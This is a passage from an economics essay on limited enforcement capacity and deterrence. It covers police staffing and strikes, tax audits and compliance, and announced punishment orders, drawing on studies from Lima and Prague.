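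The extra arrests also take up court time, which hiring police does not increase. Chalfin and colleagues suggest decriminalising possession of small amounts of drugs to reduce the racial gap. Doing so would also leave the courts with fewer cases.

### Staffing losses since 2020

Many American police departments lost officers after the protests of 2020, and some took years to replace them. The estimates above imply that these losses explain only a small part of the nearly 30% rise in murder that year. With an elasticity of −0.67, a department that lost 5% of its officers should expect about 3% more murders. Much of the increase also came before the wave of resignations, and murders fell sharply in 2023 and 2024 while many departments were still short of staff.

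A fall in murders while police forces shrank doesn't show that losing officers was harmless, because murders might have fallen further with full staffing. The period is a poor quasi-experiment because the pandemic and the protests affected crime directly. They also changed how often officers stopped people and how willing residents were to call the police, and a count of officers doesn't capture any of these effects.

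### When the police stop work

Ordinary changes in staffing are small, so they can't show what happens when enforcement nearly disappears. A few cities have found out.

In September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark disbanded the police and deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps. Improvised guards kept what order they could for the rest of the war. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenæs reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to about a hundred, and that insurance claims for theft rose at least as steeply. Courts imposed much heavier sentences on the few offenders they convicted, but this didn't make up for the low risk of being caught.

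Fraud and embezzlement did not increase noticeably. An employer who finds money missing often knows who took it, so losing the police made less difference to the risk of being caught. The contrast with robbery is better evidence of the police's effect than the tenfold rise in robberies alone, which wartime shortages and the spread of weapons might partly explain. People might also have exaggerated their insurance claims, knowing that nobody would investigate.

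Montreal's police went on strike on the morning of 7 October 1969 and stayed out for about 16 hours. Robbers held up several banks during the day. In the evening, taxi drivers attacked the garage of a company that had a monopoly on airport pickups, and people began smashing windows and looting shops in the city centre. A provincial police officer was shot dead. Soldiers and provincial police helped restore order that night. The worst looting started after an angry crowd had gathered over another grievance, so the lack of police may have been necessary for the riot but not enough to start it.

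The police strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo lasted much longer. Brazil's state military police, who carry out ordinary patrols, are not allowed to strike, so in February 2017 their relatives blocked the gates of the barracks. About 200 people were killed in roughly three weeks, around three times the usual number. The increase might have been larger if soldiers had not arrived within days and schools, shops and bus services had not closed. But gang members may have used the opportunity to kill people they would otherwise have killed later, and monthly figures can't separate those murders from additional ones.

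All three cases involve a near-total loss of patrols, unlike New York's slowdown in the winter of 2014–15, which had a different result. After a gunman killed two officers in their patrol car, police who were already in a dispute with the mayor sharply reduced summonses and arrests for minor offences for several weeks. Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe (2017) found that complaints of major crimes fell slightly during the slowdown and shortly afterwards.

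The slowdown is reasonable evidence that a city can do without many minor summonses for a few weeks, but not that it can do without police. New York's officers were still on the street and still answered emergency calls, so a burglar had little reason to feel safer. They may also have had more time for serious crime. Sullivan and O'Keeffe relied on complaints, however, so their data may miss crimes that people didn't report because they distrusted the police or thought they wouldn't respond.

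### Whether there is a tipping point

Together, these studies show that police presence deters crime, but not whether crime has two stable levels, because very different responses can produce the same average effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 towns like the one with varied gains, each town can punish 33 violators. Ninety-eight are in the low-violation equilibrium with 25 violators each, and two are in the high-violation equilibrium with 55 each. If every town raises its capacity to 34, violations stay the same in the 98 towns and fall to 25 in each of the other two. Total violations drop from 2,560 to 2,500, or 2.3%, after a 3% increase in capacity. A researcher would report an elasticity of about −0.8, well within the range of the real estimates, although no individual town had that elasticity. One hundred towns with a single equilibrium and a modest response to policing could produce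 the same figure.

Studies could look at individual places as well as averages. If tipping points are common, extra police should have little effect in most places and a dramatic effect in the few where violations only slightly exceed what the authorities can handle. Random jumps in small towns' crime figures would make this pattern hard to see, so researchers would need many places and several years of data.

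Temporary changes in police numbers test more directly whether crime can settle at a new level. In London, crime returned after the extra police left at the end of six weeks, which is evidence against a lasting shift to lower crime there. But thieves knew the deployment was temporary, and it may have been too small or too short to reach a tipping point. In Montreal and Espírito Santo, disorder subsided once the police went back to work, so a brief loss of enforcement did not leave either place in a high-crime equilibrium. However, soldiers had helped restore order in both, so the authorities did more than return to their old capacity.

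A better experiment would choose many similar drug markets or car-theft hotspots, assign them at random to police surges of different lengths, and keep measuring crime for months after the officers left. If there are two equilibria, only the longer surges should have a lasting effect. The researchers would also have to track arrests and crime on nearby streets, to check that offenders had not gone to prison or moved a few blocks away.

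## Audit capacity and tax compliance

Tax authorities can test deterrence more rigorously than police forces can, because they can choose at random whose records to check. They can also audit only a small share of taxpayers. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1% of individual tax returns, and the usual reasoning about deterrence implies that this is far too few to keep people honest.

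### Why so few people evade

The standard economic model of tax evasion, from Allingham and Sandmo's *Income tax evasion* (1972), applies the deterrence condition to a person deciding how much income to report. Suppose a self-employed plumber pays tax at 30% and is thinking of leaving $10,000 off her return, which would save her $3,000. If auditors find the missing income, she must pay the $3,000 plus a penalty of 75% of that tax, the US rate for civil fraud, for a total of $5,250. On average, she gains by hiding the money if the risk of detection is below 57%. At a risk of 1%, the expected cost of hiding it is $52.50.

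Caution doesn't explain why people pay their taxes. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, describes the 1972 model as a choice under uncertainty by someone who dislikes risk. In such a model, a cautious person hides less income than a bold one but still hides some when the odds are favourable, because hiding the first few dollars puts very little at stake. Yet the IRS estimates that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time.

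The audit rate badly understates the risk of detection for most income. An employee who leaves out half her pay can be caught without an audit, because her employer has already reported her wages and a computer can compare the two figures.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an audit experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The audited filers had left out well under 1% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the authority, but about 40% of the income that no third party reported. Since third parties reported about 95% of Danish income, the overall evasion rate was about 2%. Even thorough auditors miss some cash earnings, so the true gap in underreporting between the two kinds of income is probably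 wider.

American figures follow the same pattern. The IRS estimated these rates of misreporting for tax years 2014 to 2016, partly from random audits.

| What the tax authority learns from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Amount reported and tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Amount reported | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some information | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
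| Little or nothing | Small businesses, farms, rents | 55% |

Withholding may explain the difference between the first two rows. When an employer deducts tax before paying wages, an evader has to ask for the money back instead of just not sending it. But wage earners differ from people with investments in other ways, so withholding may not account for all of it.

Third-party reporting protects a tax system from swamping because computers can match many more wage statements without a proportional increase in work. Staff still have to follow up the mismatches, and the IRS pursues only some of them. Employers and banks act as gatekeepers by reporting income. Where no third party does this, auditors have to find the evasion themselves.

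### Hiding among other low returns

The IRS chooses which returns to audit partly by scoring each one with a secret formula that estimates how likely an audit is to find more tax. This makes good use of a small staff when evasion is rare, but it can fail when evasion is common, because a false return may then look much like everyone else's.

Suppose ten plumbers each earn $80,000, and the tax office audits anyone who reports over $15,000 less than the average of the other nine. If only one plumber reports $50,000, that plumber is $30,000 below the average of the others, and the office audits them. If five report $50,000, each is about $16,700 below the average of the rest, and the office audits all five. If a sixth joins them, each of the six is about $13,300 below, and the office audits nobody.

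Six evaders are therefore past a tipping point, caused by a failure of detection rather than a shortage of auditors. Even with twice the staff, the office would audit none of them under the same rule, because with this many evaders it can no longer recognise a suspicious return. This failure adds to any dilution of the auditors' time.

Alm and McKee (2004), in *Tax compliance as a coordination game*, studied this problem in a laboratory experiment. A player's chance of an audit depended on how far their reported income was from the average that the others reported, so players who wanted to cheat had to guess how much the rest would cheat. The most effective policy combined this rule with some random audits, which are hard to evade by blending in. In the plumbers' case, a single random audit would also reveal that $50,000 is not a normal income for the trade. The IRS uses random audits partly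 to update its formula with this kind of information.

In Alm and McKee's experiment, everyone in a group had the same income, which should make it easier for them to agree on a plausible lie. Outside the laboratory, a plumber doesn't know what other plumbers earn or report, but she may share an accountant with them or follow the same online advice about what the tax office will accept.

In *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, Tan and Yim (2011) tested dilution more directly, with 192 students in groups of eight. Each player received €25 or €10, and a player with €25 could save €10 in tax by reporting €10. A computer could audit at most two of the low reports, chosen at random. Players caught cheating paid the €10 tax plus a €10 fine, so cheating paid on average if the chance of being audited was below one in two.

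In one version, each player had an even chance of the high income, so there were usually enough honest low reports for a cheat to hide among. Even if every other player was honest, a cheat had about a 49% chance of being audited, so cheating was profitable whatever the others did. In another version, nine players in ten had the high income. A lone cheat then had about a 95% chance of being audited, but the chance fell to 25% if everybody cheated. That version has both a low-violation and a high-violation equilibrium, like the towns in the earlier examples.

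The players did not evade en masse. Compliance was higher in the version with two equilibria than in a comparison game where every low report had a fixed 40% chance of an audit. Tan and Yim concluded that uncertainty about other people can deter evasion. The comparison isn't perfect, because only half the players in the fixed-rate game had high incomes, although in theory that share should not affect compliance in that game. The players also couldn't talk to one another, and a group that could might have reached the outcome where everyone cheats.

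Players' reactions to an audit also depended on how audits were assigned. Under the fixed rate, players cheated more just after an audit, as if a second one were unlikely to follow. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after the belief that shells don't land twice in the same place. When the number of audits was limited, players became more honest after an audit. They may have taken the audit as a sign that few others had filed low reports and that the risk was therefore high.

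A tax office that compares returns can also adjust for good and bad years. Airlines earned less after the September 2001 attacks, so low reports from all of them were plausible. An office that audits every firm reporting income below a fixed level wastes its time in a bad year and misses evaders in a good one. Sanchez Villalba (2007), in *Tax Evasion as a Global Game (TEGG) in the laboratory*, compared this fixed cut-off with a rule that makes a firm more likely to be audited when other firms report more. In an experiment with 76 participants, the comparative rule worked better for the tax office.

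The weakness of a comparative rule is that if every firm under-reports in a good year, the reports look the same to the tax office as those from a bad year. Participants in a laboratory experiment played in pairs under this rule, and when the office was moderately strict, each did best by matching the other's choice to evade or comply. The result shows that the rule can work despite this danger, but an experiment with pairs of strangers is a mild test of it.

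Another rule is to audit whoever reports the least, which gives evaders less protection when many others evade too. If ten people with the same income all report $50,000, any of them can avoid an audit by reporting a dollar more, and the others then have the same reason to go higher. In theory, reports climb until people are honest. Participants in laboratory experiments have complied more under this rule than under the fixed cut-off that theory recommends. In practice, though, the person who reports the least may be poor, and auditing her takes time without recovering anything. The rule works best among people whose true incomes are known to be similar.

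After the pandemic, the IRS received many doubtful claims for a tax credit that Congress had offered to employers who kept paying their staff. Promoters had advertised the credit to businesses that did not qualify. In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims. The next year it reviewed more than a million claims and judged that 10 to 20% showed clear signs of error and another 60 to 70% carried an unacceptable risk. The IRS could limit its losses by withholding payment, an option it would not have had if the same businesses had left income off their returns.

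### What an audit is worth

An audit can affect what people pay for years afterwards. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) measured this with IRS records of in-person audits in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. Each dollar spent on auditing returns for 2010 to 2014 brought in an average of $2.17 at first, ranging from $0.96 for people in the bottom half of the income distribution to $6.29 for the richest 0.1%. Audits of the richest group took an average of 65 hours instead of 28, but the extra tax more than covered the cost of the extra time.

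Boning and colleagues measured the later effects of audits by comparing people the IRS had selected at random for audit with similar people it had not audited. Those audited paid more tax throughout the 14 years in the data. In present value, the later payments came to 3.2 times the sum from the audit itself. They counted these payments and allowed for the fact that some costs, such as buildings, don't rise with each extra audit. They estimated that another dollar spent auditing people in the bottom half by income would raise just over $5, while a dollar spent auditing those between the 90th and 99th percentiles would raise nearly $13.

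The random assignment makes the estimated average effect on later payments convincing. The effect could not be measured precisely for the richest 1%, so Boning and colleagues calculate the still higher return from auditing that group by assuming that an audit changes its behaviour as much as everyone else's. The estimates also leave out people who pay more because they hear of somebody else's audit, as the Austrian neighbours did with the television fee, so the true return could be higher.

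Most American audits of individuals are done by post, and these results don't extend to them. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits raise later compliance, while audits by post sometimes lower it. Many people apparently don't realise that a letter asking for documents is an audit, and 40% of recipients never reply. Others may conclude that the IRS checked one item and missed the rest. A tax authority that replaces visits with letters can therefore report more audits while deterring less evasion.

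In the year after the audits, Kleven and colleagues sent letters warning of another audit to randomly chosen people in both halves of the Danish sample. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that there was an even chance of one. People who received a letter reported more income than those who did not, and the certain threat had the larger effect. Dina Pomeranz (2015) studied audit warnings sent to more than 100,000 firms in Chile that paid value-added tax. The increase in reported sales was mainly in sales to consumers, who have little reason to keep a receipt. Both parties already had records of sales between firms, so there was less to correct.

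Warning people of an audit can also lead some of them to report less income. In 1995 the state of Minnesota sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter saying it would closely examine their returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian (2001) found that, compared with similar taxpayers who got no letter, people with low and middle incomes reported more income, but people with high incomes reported less. The researchers suggested that wealthy people, who have professional advisers, may treat a return as an opening bid in a negotiation.

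Warning letters cost almost nothing, which makes them attractive to a tax authority short of auditors, but their effect eventually depends on audit capacity. An office that can carry out 500 audits can truthfully promise a certain audit to 500 people. If it sends the same promise to 50,000, only one recipient in a hundred will be audited. The first year's returns might still improve, but many recipients would then know that they had not been audited. Most letter experiments are too short to show how those people respond.

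### Less capacity at the IRS

American audit rates fell steeply in the 2010s. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had audited 0.9% of individual returns for 2010 and 0.25% for 2019. For people with incomes of at least $10 million, the rate fell from about one in five to about one in 25. Some audits of 2019 returns were still to come, so the final rates for that year were somewhat higher.

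In the simple model, the audit cuts would hardly matter to the plumber. Her expected cost of hiding $10,000 falls from $47 to $13, but she saves $3,000 in tax either way. Similarly, everyone in the town of 100 broke the rule whether capacity was 10 or 66. The cuts are more likely to have changed behaviour among top earners, for whom an audit used to be a real possibility.

Nobody has a good measure of whether evasion rose. The IRS estimates that people paid 85% of what they owed for 2022, but that projection assumes they behaved as they had in 2014 to 2016, so it can't show whether compliance changed. Boning and colleagues found that in the years when audit rates fell by 40%, revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same at every income level. If evasion had spread quickly, auditors should have found more of it. This is only weak evidence against a rapid cascade, because the IRS doesn't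 audit typical returns and few taxpayers would have known that the risk had fallen.

In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years, including $45.6 billion for enforcement. Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad*, a critical note from a think tank, describes how the 2024 budget deal brought forward a $10 billion cut in enforcement funds. By March 2025 Congress had cancelled about $42 billion in all, nearly all of it meant for enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office forecast in 2024 that cancelling $20 billion would reduce revenue by $44 billion over a decade, though that figure depends on which audits the IRS gives up.

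The number of audits had not recovered before the cuts took effect. The IRS closed about 583,000 audits in fiscal year 2023 and 506,000 in 2024. Extra funding can lower the number at first, because experienced auditors have to leave their own cases to train new ones.

The IRS then lost about a quarter of its staff in a few months. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency, reported in June 2025 that the workforce had fallen from about 102,000 to 76,000, largely through offers that paid people to resign. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the losses included about a quarter of revenue agents, who carry out the most complex in-person audits, the ones with the highest measured returns.

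The 2026 filing season was the first full one with the smaller staff. The Taxpayer Advocate had expected most people to file and receive refunds without trouble, but worried about those whose returns ran into problems. Filing-season statistics cover returns processed, refunds paid and calls answered. Computers handle most electronic returns, so the season can go smoothly while audit capacity collapses. Total tax reported isn't a good guide to honesty either, because a law passed in July 2025 cut many people's tax for that year.

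The IRS generally has until April 2029 to question a return filed on time in 2026, so the audit rate for those returns will remain uncertain for years, and the amount of evasion for even longer. Evasion could rise sooner than it did in the 2010s, if it rose then at all, because the resignations of 2025 were national news, while the earlier fall in audit rates drew little public notice.

### Tax morale and trust

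Many researchers think this approach overstates how much audits increase compliance. They point to tax morale, people's willingness to pay because they think it is right. *Effects of Tax Morale on Tax Compliance* (Martinez-Vazquez, Cummings and colleagues, 2005) reports laboratory experiments in several countries and attributes the differences in compliance to how fair people thought the tax administration was, what they felt they got for their taxes and what they thought of their government. Surveys in the same countries gave similar results.

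Alm, Bloomquist and McKee (2016), in *When You Know Your Neighbour Pays Taxes*, found that people are more likely to file and report their income when they believe that others do, though giving them information about others does not always help. People who pay because their neighbours do may keep paying even after the tax office loses half its auditors.

The Danish experiment is the evidence hardest to reconcile with this view. Evasion was rare for income that third parties reported and common for income that only the taxpayer reported. If Danes pay because they trust their government, they should report both honestly. Less honest people may choose self-employment, which would account for part of the gap. But Kleven and colleagues also found that traits such as age, sex and church membership predicted evasion poorly, while having income that nobody else reported predicted it much better.

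Morale explains some tax compliance that deterrence can't. Americans report nearly half of their income even when the IRS gets little or no information about it from third parties, though the risk of an audit should persuade almost nobody. A church tax in Bavaria gives a clearer measure of morale because the parish had never enforced it. Nadja Dwenger and colleagues (2016) found that about a fifth of people there paid at least what they owed with no threat of punishment. The rest paid less or nothing, and letters announcing a real chance of an audit raised payments. The sums were small and the creditor was a church, so the share might be quite different for an income tax.

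Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan combined the results of many experiments with letters to taxpayers and found that warnings about audits and penalties raised compliance more on average than messages about fairness or public services. However, a single letter is a poor test of how trust in government affects compliance. It can remind people what taxes pay for, but their trust that the government spends the money well builds up over decades.

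When a tax authority is losing auditors, people who pay out of duty help protect it against swamping. They are probably most common in countries where people trust the state. Their numbers could fall even if the odds of an audit stay the same, for instance if they come to think that the rich no longer pay.

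## Deterring a group by announcing who is punished first

An agency that can't hire more staff may still deter more people by announcing the order in which it will punish them. Kleiman explained why with a game between two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person. Al chooses first, and Bob sees Al's choice before making his own. Both care only about their own money, and neither minds risk.

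Suppose the enforcer picks at random whom to punish when both violate. If Al violates, Bob can comply for $10 or violate and face an even chance of losing $15, which costs him $7.50 on average, so he violates too. Al can predict this, so he also expects to lose $7.50 by violating and $10 by complying. Both therefore violate, and the enforcer punishes one of them.

Suppose the enforcer announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al would be certain to lose $15 by violating, so he complies. Bob would then be the only violator and also certain to lose $15, so he complies too, and the enforcer punishes nobody. Naming Bob first works equally well, because Al then knows that Bob will comply, which would leave Al violating alone.

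The enforcer threatens a single $15 penalty in both versions. When the enforcer chooses whom to punish at random, Al and Bob each face an expected loss of $7.50, which is too small to deter either of them. When the enforcer announces that Al comes first, Al faces the full $15 until he complies, and then Bob does.

### Extending the order to a whole town

In the earlier town of 100 identical people, authorities who chose whom to punish at random needed the capacity to punish 67 people to rule out universal violation. If they publish the order in which they will punish violators, they need enough capacity for only one.

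Suppose 100 residents are numbered in the order they would be punished. Resident 1 is certain to be punished if she violates, so she complies. Resident 2 can work this out, sees that she is next, and complies too. Chassang and colleagues proved that the same reasoning holds at every position, since anyone who expects everyone ahead of them to comply must also expect to be punished for violating. If everyone reasons this way, universal compliance is the only outcome.

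Extra capacity still helps, because it shortens the chain of reasoning. If the authorities can punish ten people, residents 1 to 10 will comply whatever they expect one another to do. Residents 11 to 20 only need to trust that the first ten understand their own interest. The chain then has ten steps instead of 100.

Residents must also believe that the authorities will keep to the order. If Al and Bob both violated, the enforcer might prefer to punish Bob because the evidence against him was better, or to punish nobody and save the expense. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) argue in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* that a promise to punish is credible if the damage to the agency's reputation from breaking it would outweigh the time and effort of keeping it. Breaking a promise damages the agency's reputation only to the extent that people are likely to notice, which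 they can easily do if the promise named a person and a date.

Each resident has to know her place in the order and be confident that the others know theirs. Resident 50 complies only if she expects the 49 people ahead of her to comply, which depends on what they expect of one another. Kapon and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments rarely carry such reasoning more than two or three steps.

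The chain also depends on self-interest, so groups whose members put something else first can defeat an announced order. If Al is willing to take the punishment so that his brother Bob can go free, the announcement deters neither of them.

### People who will violate anyway

Punishing someone who cannot be deterred uses up capacity that would otherwise threaten the next person in the announced order. Suppose the authorities can punish 20 people in the town with varied gains, where 25 of the 100 people will violate even if punishment is certain.

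If the authorities announce that they will punish the 25 undeterrable people first, those people violate anyway and use up all 20 punishments. The other 75 people then face no punishment, so they violate too. If the authorities instead put the 75 deterrable people first, all 75 comply.

| How the authorities choose whom to punish | Violators | Punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Undeterrable people first | 100 | 20 |
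| At random | 82 | 20 |
| Deterrable people first | 25 | 20 |

An announced order of punishment deters each person only while the number of undeterrable people ahead of them is smaller than the number the enforcer can punish. An order that puts too many undeterrable people first is therefore worse than no order.

When undeterrable people are scattered through a long list, the chain stops partway down, at a point that Chassang and colleagues calculated. If a government can audit 5% of taxpayers and 20% are unable to pay, the threat reaches the first quarter of the list, because the people in that quarter who can't pay make up 5% of all taxpayers and use up every audit. A harsher penalty does almost nothing to deter the rest, who face almost no risk of an audit.

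An agency seldom knows who will respond to a threat, but it can estimate the chances. Kapon and colleagues rank taxpayers by the revenue the agency expects from threatening them, divided by the capacity it expects to use. If a taxpayer owes $1,000 and has a 50% chance of being unable to pay, the expected revenue is $500 and the expected use is half a collection, for a score of 1,000. A taxpayer who owes $400 and has a 20% chance of being unable to pay scores 1,600 and ranks higher.

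This ranking conflicts with the common view that the authorities should deal with the worst offenders first. A police chief who announced that the most violent men in the city ranked last would have trouble keeping her job. But if the ranking works, people at the bottom can still be punished. In the town, all 20 punishments fall on undeterrable people, even though they rank last, because nobody ahead of them violates. If the authorities misjudge people and 20 of the supposedly deterrable residents violate, those residents use up all the punishments and the worst offenders go free.

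Estimates based on past behaviour also give people a reason not to pay. Someone who has always paid when threatened looks deterrable and moves up the list, while someone who ignores every letter moves down. Kapon and colleagues found that records of past payments improved their predictions, but recognised that using these records could discourage people from paying.

### A queue for traffic fines

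Every year, Prague drops well over 100,000 minor traffic cases because the time limit for pursuing them has passed. Drivers can settle a case by paying a small fine, and those who ignore it risk a more expensive legal process. But the city can start that process against so few of these drivers that many are better off ignoring the fine.

*Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl, 2023) proposes putting such drivers in a queue. Each driver knows his position and can pay in instalments, which go to a charity or a road fund. At regular intervals the city sorts the queue by average payment so far, lowest first, and prosecutes a fixed number of drivers from the front. Drivers leave when they have paid the full fine, when the city prosecutes them or when their cases expire. New offenders join at the back.

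A driver wants to pay just a little more than the people around him. They want the same, so each has a reason to outbid the others until everyone pays the full fine. This would happen at once if all drivers paid attention, but some forget. A driver may escape without paying if the city will prosecute forgetful drivers before him.

To see how much forgetting matters, consider a single round in which drivers pay either the whole fine or nothing. Suppose the city will prosecute one driver, prosecution costs the driver four times the fine, and each driver has a 5% chance of forgetting to pay. If everyone ahead intends to pay, the driver in place *n* faces prosecution only if all *n* − 1 of them remember. He should pay if

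4 × 0.95^(*n* − 1) > 1

The tenth driver has a 63% chance of prosecution if he doesn't pay. Refusing would cost him about two and a half fines on average, so he pays. For the 28th driver, the chance is 25.03% and paying is still very slightly cheaper, but for the 29th it is 23.8% and he does better to refuse. Sychrovsky and colleagues call the first position where refusing is worthwhile the "critical position". Here it is 29, so the first 28 drivers try to pay.

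If the city instead chose at random and nobody paid, each driver in a group of *N* would expect to lose 4/*N* times the fine. Random selection can therefore rule out mass refusal only in a group smaller than four.

Random selection could do better than the queue if drivers trusted one another to pay. In a group of 50, a lone refuser would share the risk only with the two or three drivers who forgot, and would expect to lose about one and a half fines. All 50 might therefore try to pay, and about 47 would remember, but all 50 might also refuse. The queue reliably brings in about 27 fines, so by using it the city gives up the chance of 47 to avoid the risk that everyone refuses.

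Reminding people to pay can be as effective as hiring staff. If the chance of forgetting fell to 2.5%, the first 55 drivers would try to pay. Prosecuting two drivers instead of one would lead only the first 53 to try. Spreading prosecutions out also helps. One prosecution in each of two rounds would bring in at least 54 fines on average, compared with 50 for two prosecutions in one round, because drivers just behind the critical position know they will soon move up.

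Sychrovsky and colleagues could not solve the full version mathematically, with its instalments and new arrivals, so they simulated it. In each round of the main setting, 32 offenders joined and the city prosecuted two. The fine was 4, prosecution cost 6, cases expired after four rounds, and each driver had a 50% chance of forgetting in any round. Some drivers followed a rule of thumb, offering more if they were on course to reach the front before their cases expired and less otherwise. Others learned by trial and error.

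Total payments rose when drivers forgot less often. They also rose when more offenders joined the queue, the opposite of enforcement swamping, because each driver had more people to outbid. But when 90% of drivers used the rule of thumb, the remaining 10% learned to pay far less than the others. In every other test, all the drivers in a run followed the same strategy. The simulations show that the queue can work if drivers behave as programmed, but they had no human participants and so don't show whether Prague's drivers would behave that way.

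### Agreements to refuse together

The 28 drivers at the front of the queue could try to defeat it by agreeing that none of them will pay. The city would then prosecute one of them, which would cost that driver four fines. If all 28 split that cost equally, each would pay a seventh of a fine instead of a whole one.

Sychrovsky and colleagues proved that such an agreement gives at least one member a reason to leave. If some members escape prosecution, they do better to keep their money than to help pay for those who are prosecuted. If the city prosecutes every member, each would have done better to pay the fine.

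The same difficulty arises with only two people, Al and Bob. Suppose the enforcer has named Al as the first to be punished, and Bob offers him $7 to violate anyway. If both keep their word, Al loses $8 and Bob loses $7, so each does better than by complying. But if Bob pays in advance, Al gains by taking the money and then complying. If Bob promises to pay afterwards, he gains by breaking the promise.

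The proof shows only that people cannot rely on such a promise. Al and Bob would both benefit from a contract they could enforce. Gangs can punish members who back out, and a protest movement can collect money for legal costs before anyone needs it. A published order of punishment is likely to work much better on thousands of drivers who have never met than on groups like these.

### Divide and conquer in contracts

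Economists call this kind of strategy divide and conquer, and they studied it in contracts before anyone tested it on tax debtors. Ilya Segal (2003) analysed contracts whose value to each person depends on who else signs. Eyal Winter (2004) asked how an employer should reward a team when each member's effort is worth more if the others also work.

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success if neither of two workers makes an effort, 50% if one does and 90% if both do. Effort costs each worker 10, and the employer pays bonuses only if the project succeeds. A worker will make an effort for a bonus of just over 25 if he expects the other to do so, but he needs just over 50 if he expects the other to do nothing. If the employer offers each of them 26, both may work or both may slack. If she offers one of them 51, he will work whatever the other does, and 26 is then enough for the other. She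 can rely on both for a total of 77, instead of the 102 she would need to offer each of them 51.

Like Al, the well-paid worker has a reason to act whatever anyone else does, and his decision determines the other worker's. But the employer has to pay the large bonus every time the project succeeds, whereas the enforcer never has to punish Al if the threat works.

### Tests in a laboratory and in Lima

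Chassang and colleagues tested an announced audit order online with 800 Americans in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points and could settle for a price that rose from 80 to 92 over 30 seconds. In every group, two players could not settle, and the computer could audit two people. Of the players who could settle, 48% did so when the computer chose whom to audit at random and 54% did so when it announced an order.

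The order worked better when players received more information. Settlement rose to 60% when they could see how many people in their group had settled, and to 67% when each could also see his current place in line as people ahead of him settled. This information apparently made the decision easier without improving players' strategic reasoning. A player who sees that he is now second in line for two audits doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do.

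In theory, nearly everyone in a large group who can settle should do so. But in a group of ten, a player near the back could reasonably hope that the two people who couldn't settle were ahead of him and would use up both audits. Some refusals were therefore sensible, and the shortfall overstates how badly people reasoned.

Kapon and colleagues ran a field test in 2021 with Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. The sample was 13,432 people who owed overdue property taxes or local service charges. The district could send thousands of legal notices a month but could take money from only about 400 bank accounts. It handled half the debtors as usual, sending notices to most of them and later seizing money from some. It ranked the rest and told the top 400 that it would begin collecting by a fixed date, on average six weeks away. When people in the top 400 paid, others took their places.

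Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the ranked group than from the other group. Kapon and colleagues preferred an estimate of 7.5%, which is less sensitive to a few large payments. The district seized money from almost the same number of people in each group, 533 and 531, but sent the ranked group about a third as many notices. The true benefit may be larger, because staff who finished early with the ranked group helped collect from the other group.

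The next 400 people on the list received letters with a 12-week deadline and a warning that they could move up at any time, but these had little effect. Everyone else in the ranked half was told only that they might move up later, and they were slightly less likely to pay than people the district handled as usual. If people had reasoned along the chain, those near the top should have paid early. The Lima results are good evidence that a specific, believable threat works on the people at the front, but they do not support the idea that it works on people further back before their turn comes.

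People also responded strongly to legal writs, the formal notices that the district had to send before it could seize money. A writ raised payments about as much as a place in the top group, even though, among debtors handled as usual, the district seized money from only 31% of those who received a writ and did not pay. Kapon and colleagues suggested sending low-ranked people an ordinary reminder that doesn't mention their rank. This gives up the publicly announced order of punishment that the theory relies on, but people who don't know they are last have less reason to feel safe.

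### Whether it is fair to name people in advance

Al can object that he and Bob are alike, so the enforcer has no good reason to threaten him first. Chassang and colleagues reply that the order matters only to people who refuse to comply. Everyone who settles does so on the same terms, so the unequal treatment is a threat that nobody has to experience. Winter's workers have a stronger complaint, because one of them earns about twice as much as the other for the same work.

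This reply is convincing when everyone can comply and the threat works. In Lima, 371 of 805 people in the top group missed their deadlines, and the district took money from 353 of them. Some of them presumably couldn't pay. A person who also couldn't pay but had a lower rank might have kept her savings, so the district treated similar people differently because of their rank.

Ranking people by how much they owe is easier to defend than ranking them by how they are likely to respond to a threat. The district later adopted a simpler version of the scheme that ranked them only by the amount owed. Simulations suggested that this version would raise revenue by about 11%, but also lead to more seizures.

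The authorities can also set the order by drawing lots. Random enforcement does this after people have decided whether to violate. If the authorities draw the lots beforehand and publish the result, everyone still has the same chance of coming first, and the threat deters more people. However, a lottery scatters people who cannot be deterred through the list, so the authorities need more capacity to reach the end of it.

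The debtors in Lima and the drivers in Prague had already failed to do something the law required. But publicly listing people who have done nothing wrong could damage their reputations, even if the authorities never punish them.

An enforcer can avoid naming anyone in advance by promising to punish violators in the order they act. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (2024) describes a lobby that wants to stop policymakers from supporting a policy. If the lobby can commit to retaliating against them in the order they speak up, nobody wants to speak first, so nobody speaks. Chassang and colleagues see the same logic in Operation Ceasefire, a 1990s Boston programme in which police promised to concentrate on the first gang to kill someone after a set date. Under such a rule, the enforcer has to be able to tell who acted first.

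Ranking people by when they act works just as well against those with a good cause. In a later version of the model, Jehiel and Leduc (2025) consider activists who must decide when to declare support for a movement. Their opponent may be a government or a police force. A government that could arrest only a few activists might still silence them all by threatening to arrest whoever speaks first.

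## Dynamic concentration: controlling one group at a time

An announced order of punishment relies on people working out what those ahead of them will do, and few of the debtors in Lima seem to have done so. Under dynamic concentration, the authorities control one group before they turn to the next, so each person only needs to see that violations in their own group lead to punishment. Kleiman argued that the authorities can reduce crime further in stages this way than they could all at once.

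The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a group small enough that the authorities can punish every violation in it.
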